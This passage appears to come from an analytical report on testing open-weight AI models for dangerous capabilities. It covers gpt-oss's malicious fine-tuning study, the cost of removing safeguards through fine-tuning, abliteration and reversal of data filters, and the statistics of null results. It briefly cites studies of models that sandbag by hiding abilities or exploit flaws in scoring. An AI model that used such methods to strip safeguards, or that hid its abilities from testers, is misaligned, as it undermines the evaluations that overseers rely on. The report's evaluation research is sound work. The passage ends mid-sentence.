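The study gives fairly good support for the claim that gpt-oss is less capable than o3, but it relies on an earlier judgement by OpenAI that o3 is below the High threshold. In July 2025 the company had already treated another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If o3 was only just below the threshold, even a small underestimate of gpt-oss's capabilities could mean that gpt-oss is above it. The threshold may also be too high for gpt-oss, if Tse and colleagues are right that open-weight models need a lower one.

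Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of the ratchet problem and ask developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

### METR's review

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside experts to criticize its method. One of them was METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR published an account of its review in October 2025. It saw an early draft of the study, a description of the training material and records of a trial run on o4-mini. It did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or say whether OpenAI should release it.

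METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Seven of the 17 concerned elicitation, six proposed further tests, three asked for information and one proposed a safeguard. OpenAI counts nine as adopted. METR's table shows eight: five on elicitation, two on further tests and one on information. OpenAI therefore followed most of the advice on how to get more out of the model but left out four of the six proposed tests.

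Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's other three biology tests, so this one seemed especially important for deciding whether a model was High. METR asked for extra checks on the test and for training material closer to it, and OpenAI added both. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so the company reran all the models on a corrected version.

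OpenAI accepted only proposals that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This limit is reasonable for a company with a release date, but no attacker faces it. It rules out, for instance, a laboratory trial with beginners or months of collecting new material from specialists. The amount of effort should depend on the threat model, but the limit makes it depend partly on the developer's timetable.

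The threat model also left out an important case. A biotechnology start-up might retrain gpt-oss at great expense for its own research and then publish the weights, which an attacker could use for free. METR noted that this case was outside its review. A developer could cover it by testing with the budget of the richest group likely to publish a retrained version, whatever that group's intentions.

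OpenAI has only partly met one of METR's urgent requests. METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement from test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

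Outsiders therefore can't tell which result would have led OpenAI to hold gpt-oss back, or whether any result would have. An undisclosed threshold may have constrained OpenAI's staff, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts them. As a compromise, METR suggests that developers whose tests change from one model to the next show concrete thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation. Other testers have been more explicit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and 67 specialists marked them. The researchers divided uplift into separate criteria and fixed them before collecting any data.

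### When to stop

Testers could always try another method, so they need a rule for when to stop. The rule is best based on a graph of score against effort. METR asked OpenAI for such graphs in biology and cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network is also suited to this, because its runs are long and each milestone earns credit.

The figures below are invented. They show the average share of an attack on the test network that an uncensored copy of M-2 completes after testers spend different amounts on one method at a time.

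| Spent on the method | Repeated attempts | Better tools | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 18% | 20% | 17% |
| $50,000 | 21% | 27% | 18% |
| $100,000 | 22% | 33% | 26% |
| $200,000 | 22% | 35% | 34% |
| $400,000 | 22% | 36% | 41% |

A tester who tried only repeated attempts would see a flat curve and report that M-2 completes 22 per cent of the attack. One who doubled the spending on training only once would gain one percentage point and might give up on the method that later works best. At $400,000 the tools have nearly stopped helping, but training still adds 7 points with each doubling, so it is too early to stop.

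The gpt-oss study has examples of such differences. In biology, asking the model many times and taking the most common answer produced a flat curve, but further training raised scores substantially on many of the tests. In cybersecurity, choosing among several next moves did little, while allowing complete new attempts kept raising the share of challenges solved. If the researchers had drawn only one curve, they could have concluded either that extra effort was useless or that it would eventually solve most of the problems, depending on which curve they drew.

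A curve can also be flat for reasons other than the model's limits, such as poor training settings or a test that counts only complete attacks. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning results vary a lot with the settings and the training material, and that nobody yet knows which combinations testers need to try. Testers can check their procedure on a model they already know has the ability.

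With these problems in mind, the two sides could agree on a rule like this before the test:

1. List the methods, the total budget and the smallest gain worth pursuing, for example 3 points.
2. Double the effort on each method in turn, and measure the score on tasks that nobody used for training or for choosing settings.
3. Leave a method when two doublings in a row have together added less than 3 points.
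4. Combine the best version of each method, and check whether the combination is still improving.
5. Stop when the combination is flat, when the budget runs out or when the score passes the danger threshold.

The three ways of stopping support different conclusions. If the score passes the threshold within the attacker's budget, the danger claim has strong support and further effort is unnecessary. If the combined curve is flat below the threshold, an attacker with somewhat more money probably wouldn't do much better with the same methods. If the money runs out while the curve is still rising, the result covers only attackers with that budget or less. That can still be good evidence that beginners with $10,000 and a copy of the model that cost $1 million to prepare couldn't do harm with it now, but it is poor evidence about what they could do in two years.

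The rule requires a test large enough to detect the gain in question. A model that succeeds at 30 per cent of 100 tasks has a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 points, so a gain of 3 points could be luck. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 900 tasks. Testers can use fewer if they compare the model's results before and after on the same tasks, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. If they can't run enough tasks even for that, they should set a larger minimum gain and state that they may have missed smaller ones.

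### The gpt-oss result a year later

The gpt-oss weights haven't changed since OpenAI released them in 2025, but the alternatives and tools available to attackers have. Stronger open-weight models now exist, so gpt-oss probably adds less to an attacker's options than it did at release. The original verdict on its marginal risk is therefore more likely to hold, though it doesn't apply to new models. The old scores are a less reliable guide to absolute risk, because better tools and scaffolds may let attackers get more out of the same weights.

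The cyber result is the most out of date. In 2025, no model in the study could get through a simulated network without hints. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real servers, and GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as a restricted closed model at building attacks. Z.ai claims that its models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

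According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai improved the model's coding and independent work solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, so anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 had the same starting point. An attacker with $1 million might not have got as far, because Z.ai had its own data and expertise. Still, the case is a reason not to generalize from gpt-oss, where extra training in hacking had added almost nothing. One likely reason for the difference is that newer models are better at managing time, using tools and persisting with a plan, general skills that gpt-oss was held back by lacking.

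Developers and governments have since tested several open-weight models, though usually with less effort than OpenAI put into gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning before release. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that includes CAISI, describes the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 as attempts to get past the safeguards with prompts. Anthropic's team went further with GLM-5.3 by removing the model's refusals.

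Meta relied mainly on benchmarks for Muse Glimmer. Its model card, also available as Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, does not mention malicious fine-tuning. Muse Glimmer scored 37 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 48 per cent for Kimi K3, which also scored higher on the other five chemistry and biology tests. Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. This is a sensible argument about marginal risk, although many more people can run Muse Glimmer because it is smaller. For cybersecurity, Meta inferred that Muse Glimmer posed moderate risk or lower because it is weaker in general than Muse Spark, which had received that rating. GLM-5.3 is a reason to be careful with such inferences, because fine-tuning can raise a model's ability in one field well above what its general level suggests.

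Researchers have also applied malicious fine-tuning to models trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) used it in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* to test how robust such a model's protections are. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) adds another method to the threat model, in which an attacker reads useful information from a model's internal calculations instead of its output.

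Z.ai has endorsed stricter standards than most developers have met. In their framework, Tse and colleagues say that developers must test a model's worst-case abilities under malicious fine-tuning before releasing open weights, and should repeat the relevant tests whenever the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release changes materially. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 first to security partners, then to a wider public through its own service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release like this gives testers a chance to keep working until further effort draws out no more capability, which a limit of 14 business days may not allow.

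## Testing claims that safeguards survive fine-tuning

Some developers accept that their model might be dangerous without its safeguards, but claim that nobody can remove those safeguards cheaply. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of further training or other alteration it can withstand. Researchers have long tried to refute claims about tamper resistance, because when one team publishes a defence along with a protected model, other teams can download the model and attack it.

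Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make this laborious. A testable claim therefore has to specify an attacker and how much effort from that attacker the safeguard can withstand. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare such claims to the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover longer attacks.

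### Steps, tokens and dollars

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the training software runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly. But a step is not a fixed amount of work, because batches and models differ in size. The cost of computing is

cost = steps × tokens per step × computation per token × price of computation

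The number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands can be misleading, because even thousands of steps may cost little. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the most durable safeguard reported so far for a language model, which was to leave hazardous biological material out of the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the whole attack needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single modern AI chip can do that in roughly ten hours. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 and that reversing the safeguard costs less than $100. Even if a full recovery took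 ten times as long, it would cost less than $1,000.

These estimates cover only the cost of renting a computer. They leave out the cost of getting suitable training material and of learning how to fine-tune a language model, either of which could be far more expensive than the computing.

| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Steps | The size of the batches and of the model |
| Examples or tokens | The size of the model, and how hard the examples are to find |
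| Computation | Falling prices |
| Money spent on computing | Collecting the data, and people's time and skill |
| Working time | How much of the work AI agents could take over |

All of these cost estimates are also too low if they count only the successful run. An attacker who needs 40 trials at $50 each pays $2,000.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Fine-tuning easily undoes ordinary refusal training. Steph Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models, and in an October 2026 interview she described removing their safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors. She did not name the models, give the cost or say how much ability the models lost. Her judgement agrees with published experiments, but without those details nobody can compare her team's results with the published ones.

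Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build something sturdier. Their method, TAR, starts with an ordinary safeguard such as unlearning, which is training meant to erase a model's knowledge of a subject. The software then simulates fine-tuning attacks on the model and adjusts the original weights so that those attacks would achieve less. It also penalizes adjustments that damage the model's other abilities:

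quantity to minimize = a × success of simulated attacks + b × damage to other abilities

The developer chooses a and b to balance the two aims. The result depends heavily on how the software scores the simulated attacks. With one scoring rule, the attacks failed for the first few steps and then quickly recovered, while with another they eventually failed all the way through. A tester who stopped after the first few steps could have mistaken a short delay for a durable defence.

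Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a limited time, for example 500 steps, and they excluded prompt-based attacks. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, 3,668 multiple-choice questions on subjects close to those needed for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. A later version claims resistance to hundreds of steps and mentions 26 attacks.

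Qi and colleagues tested TAR and RepNoise within the original threat model. RepNoise is a defence that scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful material. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the same attack five times with the examples in random order. In two settings, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one that had never had the defence. Random variation between runs also broke TAR. Small changes to the training software, the attack settings or the format of the test questions could also change the results drastically.

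An attacker needs only one successful fine-tuning run. If a defence fails in one run out of five, a tester who makes a single run will miss the weakness 80 per cent of the time, so the severity of that test for the claim that the defence holds is only 20 per cent. Five runs raise the severity to 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵), and ten runs raise it to 89 per cent. Reporting the average of the runs would hide the weakness again.

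In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared defences on a larger scale. They used eight unlearning methods to produce 65 versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then attacked them in 11 ways, five through the input and six by altering the model's weights or internal calculations. The table shows results for the original model and four of the methods. Guessing would score 25 per cent on the hazardous questions.

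| Version | Hazardous questions, before attack | After the strongest tampering | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps, bringing back knowledge that had apparently been erased. A model can't learn a whole field of biology in 16 steps, so the knowledge must still have been there. TAR resisted the attacks best, but the model it protected was barely fluent.

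To reward methods that remove hazardous knowledge without ruining the model, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (fall in hazardous score − fall in general ability) ÷ (original hazardous score − score from guessing)

Representation rerouting lowered the hazardous score by 44 points and general ability by about 1, so it scored 43 ÷ 45, or 0.96. TAR lowered them by 42 and 38 points and scored 0.09. Half of the general-ability figure comes from the conversation score. TAR lost only 10 points on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so a tester who used that test alone would have missed most of the damage. Che and colleagues trained most of the TAR versions themselves, and TAR's inventors might have preserved more fluency.

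### Attacks that need no training

TAR's developers set aside prompt-based attacks, and most research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning. But an attacker can choose any method that works. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM against abliteration and a simple manipulation of the input, neither of which requires fine-tuning. SEAM is designed so that harmful fine-tuning wrecks the model's general performance.

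SEAM failed badly. On three sets of harmful requests, the protected 8-billion-parameter model answered at most 2 per cent before abliteration and between 73 and 96 per cent afterwards. TAR did better, though the share answered rose from 5 to 26 per cent on one set and from 4 to 62 per cent on another. On the third set, the TAR model already answered 29 per cent before abliteration, which added only 4 percentage points.

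Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of abliteration worked. This favours the attacker, but trying too few variants can also mislead. When they used a single variant, chosen in advance on separate requests, the rates for SEAM on three sets of requests were 58, 84 and 8 per cent. With five variants, the 8 per cent rose to 90, so a tester who tried only one could have declared SEAM safe on that set.

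These results show that withstanding fine-tuning doesn't make a model safe to release. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. The results don't refute what TAR's developers claimed, because they had promised resistance only to fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues also trained the protected models themselves and tested TAR as a safeguard for refusals, whereas its developers had concentrated on hazardous knowledge.

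Defences other than TAR and SEAM show the same pattern. According to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a review by Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best defences withstand only several hundred when another team attacks them. The gap can arise without dishonesty. When Tamirisa and colleagues found attacks that broke intermediate versions of TAR, for example, they added them to their test. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but it means that the final version had already been adapted to some of the attacks in its own test, whereas outsiders bring attacks that played no part in the design.

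### Removing the knowledge instead

If developers filter hazardous material out of the training data, an attacker has to teach the model the missing subject, which takes much longer than removing its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering did not affect general abilities, and Casper and colleagues put the computing it required at less than 1 per cent of that used to train the model.

When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the study, Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is true only of the attempts that the researchers made, and a longer one would still be cheap. An attacker may not need to train the model at all, because *Deep Ignorance* also found that filtered models could use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt. A tester should therefore let the model search the web or read relevant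 papers, as a real user could. Filtering may protect against very little if the facts are easy to find, but it is more useful when they are scattered or hard to recognize, because the attacker then has to find them without the model's help.

Filters also vary in how much of a model's ability they remove. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. This reduced the model's accuracy above chance on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25 per cent, that would be equivalent to a fall from 50 per cent to about 42. The model therefore still had about two-thirds of the measured ability before anyone tampered with it.

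Filtering had no clear effect in the gpt-oss study, but this is weak evidence about stricter filters. OpenAI had only halved some data sets, and Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a different model rather than an unfiltered version of itself. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out entire scientific fields can build durable safeguards, while filtering for toxicity or narrow scientific topics does not. They leave open whether filtering can work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

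### Filters in biological models

Developers also filter training data as a safeguard for models trained on DNA or protein sequences. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans and recovered some of the ability that filtering had removed.

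*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests that measures how well models predict viral sequences, the effects of mutations and the severity of infections. In some cases, fine-tuning rapidly restored knowledge that had been filtered out of the training data. A simple statistical tool could also extract useful information from the filtered models' internal calculations, which suggests that the information was present before fine-tuning.

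These studies could not show how much of the lost ability fine-tuning had restored, because nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, solved this problem by training their own models from scratch, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. They trained unfiltered and filtered versions in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with several filtered versions at each size. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms.

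Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly changed their predictions for other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For mutations in non-viral proteins, the gains were almost equal, at 0.232 and 0.231.

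The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had left out. Restoring the ability to predict viral proteins cost about $1 in computing for the model with 150 million parameters, about $14 for the one with 650 million and $47 to $79 for the one with 3 billion. The recovered models were slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than their gain on viral ones. With further training, the recovered model came within 0.001 of the unfiltered one on the mutation tests, so it could be used in its place.

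The cost might become an obstacle for much larger models, as Maiwald and colleagues suggest. Between the two largest sizes, the cost of recovery rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that continued, recovery wouldn't cost $10,000 until a model was more than 100 times as large as the biggest one in the study. This is a long way to extrapolate from so few models, each trained only once.

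The filter also worked unevenly, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, one family of viruses accounted for about 77 per cent of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. A developer concerned about a particular group of viruses should measure the effect on that group. The tests measure prediction rather than the ability to design or make anything, and Maiwald and colleagues say no one yet has a way to translate the scores into biological risk.

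Their cost figures leave out the work of finding and preparing the data. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black tested how much of that work an AI agent could do. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, spent a weekend in March 2026 repeating the Evo 2 experiment with Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent assembled a data set from public sources, adapted published software and ran the training, and it never refused. The experiment cost about $760.

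The result is less clear than the process. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between at each position. DNA has four letters, so guessing at random gives a perplexity of 4. On the sequences used for training, median perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44, but memorization could explain part of that drop. On the sequences held back for testing, it fell from 3.60 to 3.09, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The test set was small and training stopped early, so a real improvement is still quite possible.

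Righetti and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and judge the current risk from the altered model to be low, because other public models perform better. Lukosiute, an AI engineer rather than a beginner, had training software that Black's team had lacked, and nobody did the same task without an agent for comparison. Even with these limits, the experiment is a good reason not to rely on the difficulty of coding as part of a safeguard. It also shows again that the number of training steps is a poor guide to cost. Lukosiute's final training run stopped after 350 steps, yet the weekend cost about 15 times as much as the estimated $50 for 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*.

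### Making a defence face a fair attack

A fair test of tamper resistance needs attackers from outside the team that built the defence, several kinds of attack, varied settings with repeated runs, and a check that the altered model still works. Hossain and colleagues built the last three into TamperBench, a public set of tools that outsiders can run on any open-weight model. They used it to attack 21 models in nine ways, including fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless data and manipulating the models' internal calculations. For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings, for a total of 7,560 trials.

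The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. They then picked the setting with the highest score, considering only altered models that had lost no more than 10 per cent of their original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, some models looked very harmful but had lost so much ability that they might have had little practical use. For every one of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 within the limit. The 21 models included five versions of a Llama model with published defences, including TAR.

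The benchmark measures whether answers look harmful and useful, not whether they are correct. Hossain and colleagues also focused on refusals, so their results don't show how filtered models would perform, although the tools can test those too. Because they looked for the worst outcome within a fixed search, they did not estimate what it would cost to produce.

The supporter might claim that no outside team can undo M-2's data filter for less than $1 million, the preparation budget the two sides have already discussed. They could count the filter as undone if an altered copy scored within 5 points of an unfiltered version on hazardous tasks and lost no more than 10 per cent of its general ability. The outside team would choose its own methods and count all its spending, including failed runs, data and wages. If it succeeded for less than $1 million, the supporter would concede.

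The developer would also have to train the unfiltered version, which could double the cost of training. A cheaper option is to train smaller pairs of models, as Maiwald and colleagues did, and use them to estimate the cost of recovery at full size. Their largest filter cost less than $80 to undo, so a similar filter would have to cost at least 12,500 times as much to undo before it could back the supporter's claim.

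## What a failure to find harm proves

Suppose 30 beginners each use an uncensored copy of M-2 for four weeks, and none of them takes over the test network. The testers looked for a harmful ability and didn't find it, which researchers call a null result. This doesn't prove that M-2 is harmless. M-2 may lack the ability, but the testers may instead have made too few attempts to see an occasional success, or they may have missed a method that works.

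Statistics can show how likely a small sample is to miss an occasional success, but not whether the testers overlooked a method that works, because the wrong method fails however often they repeat it. To judge that, the two sides need separate evidence of how good the testers are at finding abilities that a model has.

### No successes in 30 attempts

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

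(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The short form works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 30 attempts it gives 10 per cent, and the exact figure is 9.5 per cent. A method that works nearly one time in ten could therefore fail 30 times in a row by chance.

An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 9.5 per cent chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 86 per cent.

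| Attempts by testers, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Attacker's chance of succeeding within 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | More than 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

These are the worst cases that the data allow, and the true rate may well be zero. But testers who make only as many attempts as the attacker can't rule out a 95 per cent chance that the attacker succeeds, however many attempts that is. To bring the worst case down to 10 per cent for an attacker who makes 20 attempts, testers need 569 failures in a row. That many attempts is practical for an AI agent attacking a simulated network, but rarely in a trial where each human participant needs four weeks.

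The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. Suppose 9.5 per cent of beginners' attempts succeed. If every beginner has that same chance on each attempt, 20 attempts give each of them an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But if 9.5 per cent of beginners have the right background and always succeed, while the rest never do, a beginner picked at random still has only a 9.5 per cent chance after 20 attempts. Real attackers fall somewhere between these cases. Their chances also change between attempts, rising as they learn from their failures and falling as they alert defenders.

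Dependence between attempts also weakens the testers' own evidence. If three testers make ten attempts each, and each tester's attempts always end the same way, the 30 attempts provide only as much evidence as three independent ones. The highest plausible success rate is then 63 per cent. Running one prompt a thousand times has the same problem. Testers should report how many different people, prompts and altered copies of the model they used, along with the total number of attempts.

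### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A null result about uplift involves two groups, so both contribute sampling error. In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The difference is −1.4 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 3.8 points

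Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 per cent range of about −9 to +6 points. This formula is rough when so few people succeed, and a method better suited to small counts gives −10 to +7.

Both ranges exclude the rise of about 22 points that Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect, and the 15-point rise that biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted in a companion survey. But the trial doesn't show whether models doubled the success rate. A doubling from 6.6 per cent would add 6.6 points, which is just outside the first range and just inside the second. The researchers' own range for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a doubling.

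A trial's power is its chance of producing a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73 per cent to detect a tripling. If models had doubled the odds, the trial would still have found no significant difference nearly two times out of three. That result on its own is therefore weak evidence that models less than double the odds, and the range of plausible differences is more informative.

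The number of people needed in each group for 80 per cent power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. Detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent takes about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had. At the hourly rate used earlier for the trial, their time alone would cost about $2.6 million. If 20 per cent of the internet group could do the task, about 80 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling. Testers can save a lot of money by running a pilot first and choosing a task that some people complete without help.

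Finding no uplift also doesn't show how high the absolute risk is. Joe Torres told Hindustan Times that the trial should temper concerns about people with no scientific background. Luca Righetti, another senior author, stressed that nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded. Both can be right, since more than half of the nine people who completed the core tasks worked without a model.

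### Showing that an effect is small

An ordinary significance test assumes that the model makes no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. Data from a small trial rarely do, so someone who wants to show that the model is harmless benefits from collecting little data. Suppose 3 of 10 people succeed with M-2 and 3 of 10 succeed without it. The observed difference is zero, but the plausible range for the true difference extends about 40 percentage points in each direction.

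Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as the smallest one that matters, and testers check whether the data contradict it. Supporters of a harmlessness claim therefore have to collect enough data to rule out a harmful effect. Equivalence tests generally check that the model neither helps nor hinders by more than the agreed amount, but a harmlessness claim needs only the upper limit, because making attackers worse at their task isn't a harm. The M-2 protocol already uses such a limit, since the harmlessness claim passes only if the whole plausible range lies below 15 points.

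A statistically significant result can also support the harmlessness claim. If 32 per cent of 5,000 people succeed with M-2 and 30 per cent of another 5,000 succeed without it, the plausible range for the increase in the success rate is about 0.2 to 3.8 percentage points. The increase from M-2 is almost certainly above zero and below 15 points.

Clearing a model takes many more participants when its true uplift is close to the limit. Suppose the baseline is the best current open model, with which 31 per cent of beginners succeed. If M-2 adds nothing, a trial with about 150 people per group has an 80 per cent chance of putting the whole range below 15 points. If M-2 adds 9 points, as in the earlier example, the trial needs about 990 people per group for the same chance. A developer who can't afford that may be tempted to run a small trial and announce that it found no significant difference,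 but the M-2 protocol would count such a result as undecided.

### Testing the testers

A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests samples known to contain it. If the test misses those, a negative result for a patient means little. Testers of AI models can use such positive controls too, but they need a model that is known to have a hidden ability.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained capable models to imitate much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. Anyone with the password can confirm that the ability is there, while a team without it sees only a weak model and has to find out whether it can do better. The experiments used harmless tasks, including programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

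Further training often recovered the hidden ability easily. On tasks that required long answers, a single good worked example often restored most of it, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one easily recognized group of problems also restored performance on others. But when the examples were often wrong, or were hard for the model to imitate, performance stayed lower however many the researchers used. If they had only poor examples but could recognize a good answer, they could still recover most of the ability by letting the model practise and rewarding its successes, provided the examples weren't too bad. These results are reassuring for tasks that testers understand well, but less so for a model that knows more than its testers, who may be unable to write good examples or recognize a good answer.

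Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits an ability if it performs well on ordinary prompts for the task, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. They explain that it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability because testers can try only some of the possible prompts. They acknowledge that their definition of possession is too narrow for open-weight models, because it leaves out abilities that a user could bring out by fine-tuning the weights.

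The two sides could add positive controls to the M-2 test by having a third party hide a harmless but difficult skill in each of ten copies of a comparable model. The third party would add some copies with nothing hidden and give them all to the testers under code names, along with M-2. The testers would put the same effort into every copy. The share of hidden skills they find is their hit rate, and the copies with nothing hidden show how often they raise a false alarm.

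Experiments with blinded teams have had mixed results. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment, three of four teams discovered that a model had learned to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), a team had to say which of five models were hiding their abilities. It judged only one correctly at first, and two when it could also train the models.

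Such small numbers make the hit rate uncertain. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent, and nine out of ten with one from about 55 to almost 100 per cent. Human teams are also hard to reuse because they can't repeat the exercise blind once they learn what was hidden.

Planted abilities may be easier to draw out than natural ones. A researcher creates the weakness with one round of training, so one round of training may be enough to reverse it. A natural ability to attack networks may depend on many smaller skills and appear only with suitable tools and plenty of time. Researchers also choose skills they can verify, so they have good examples, which testers of a new danger may lack. Taylor and colleagues warn that real underperformance could be harder to overcome than the kind they planted. They add that deliberately trained concealment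 may be harder to detect than concealment that arises by accident, so tests with planted abilities can err in either direction.

Testers can reduce this problem by including natural examples. An organizer could give them an old model whose ability earlier testers underestimated, without telling them what later work found. gpt-oss would suit a simple exercise, because its biology score rose so much after OpenAI altered it. Anyone who had read about that result could not take part. Until such exercises produce results, it is sensible to treat a hit rate on planted abilities as an upper estimate.

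### From a null result to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how far a null result should lower the probability that a model is dangerous. If a harmless model always produces a null result, then

P(dangerous, given a null result) = prior × (1 − hit rate) ÷ [prior × (1 − hit rate) + (1 − prior)]

The prior is the probability of danger before the test. Suppose it is 30 per cent. A team that finds real dangers 60 per cent of the time will miss them 40 per cent of the time, so its null result leaves a probability of

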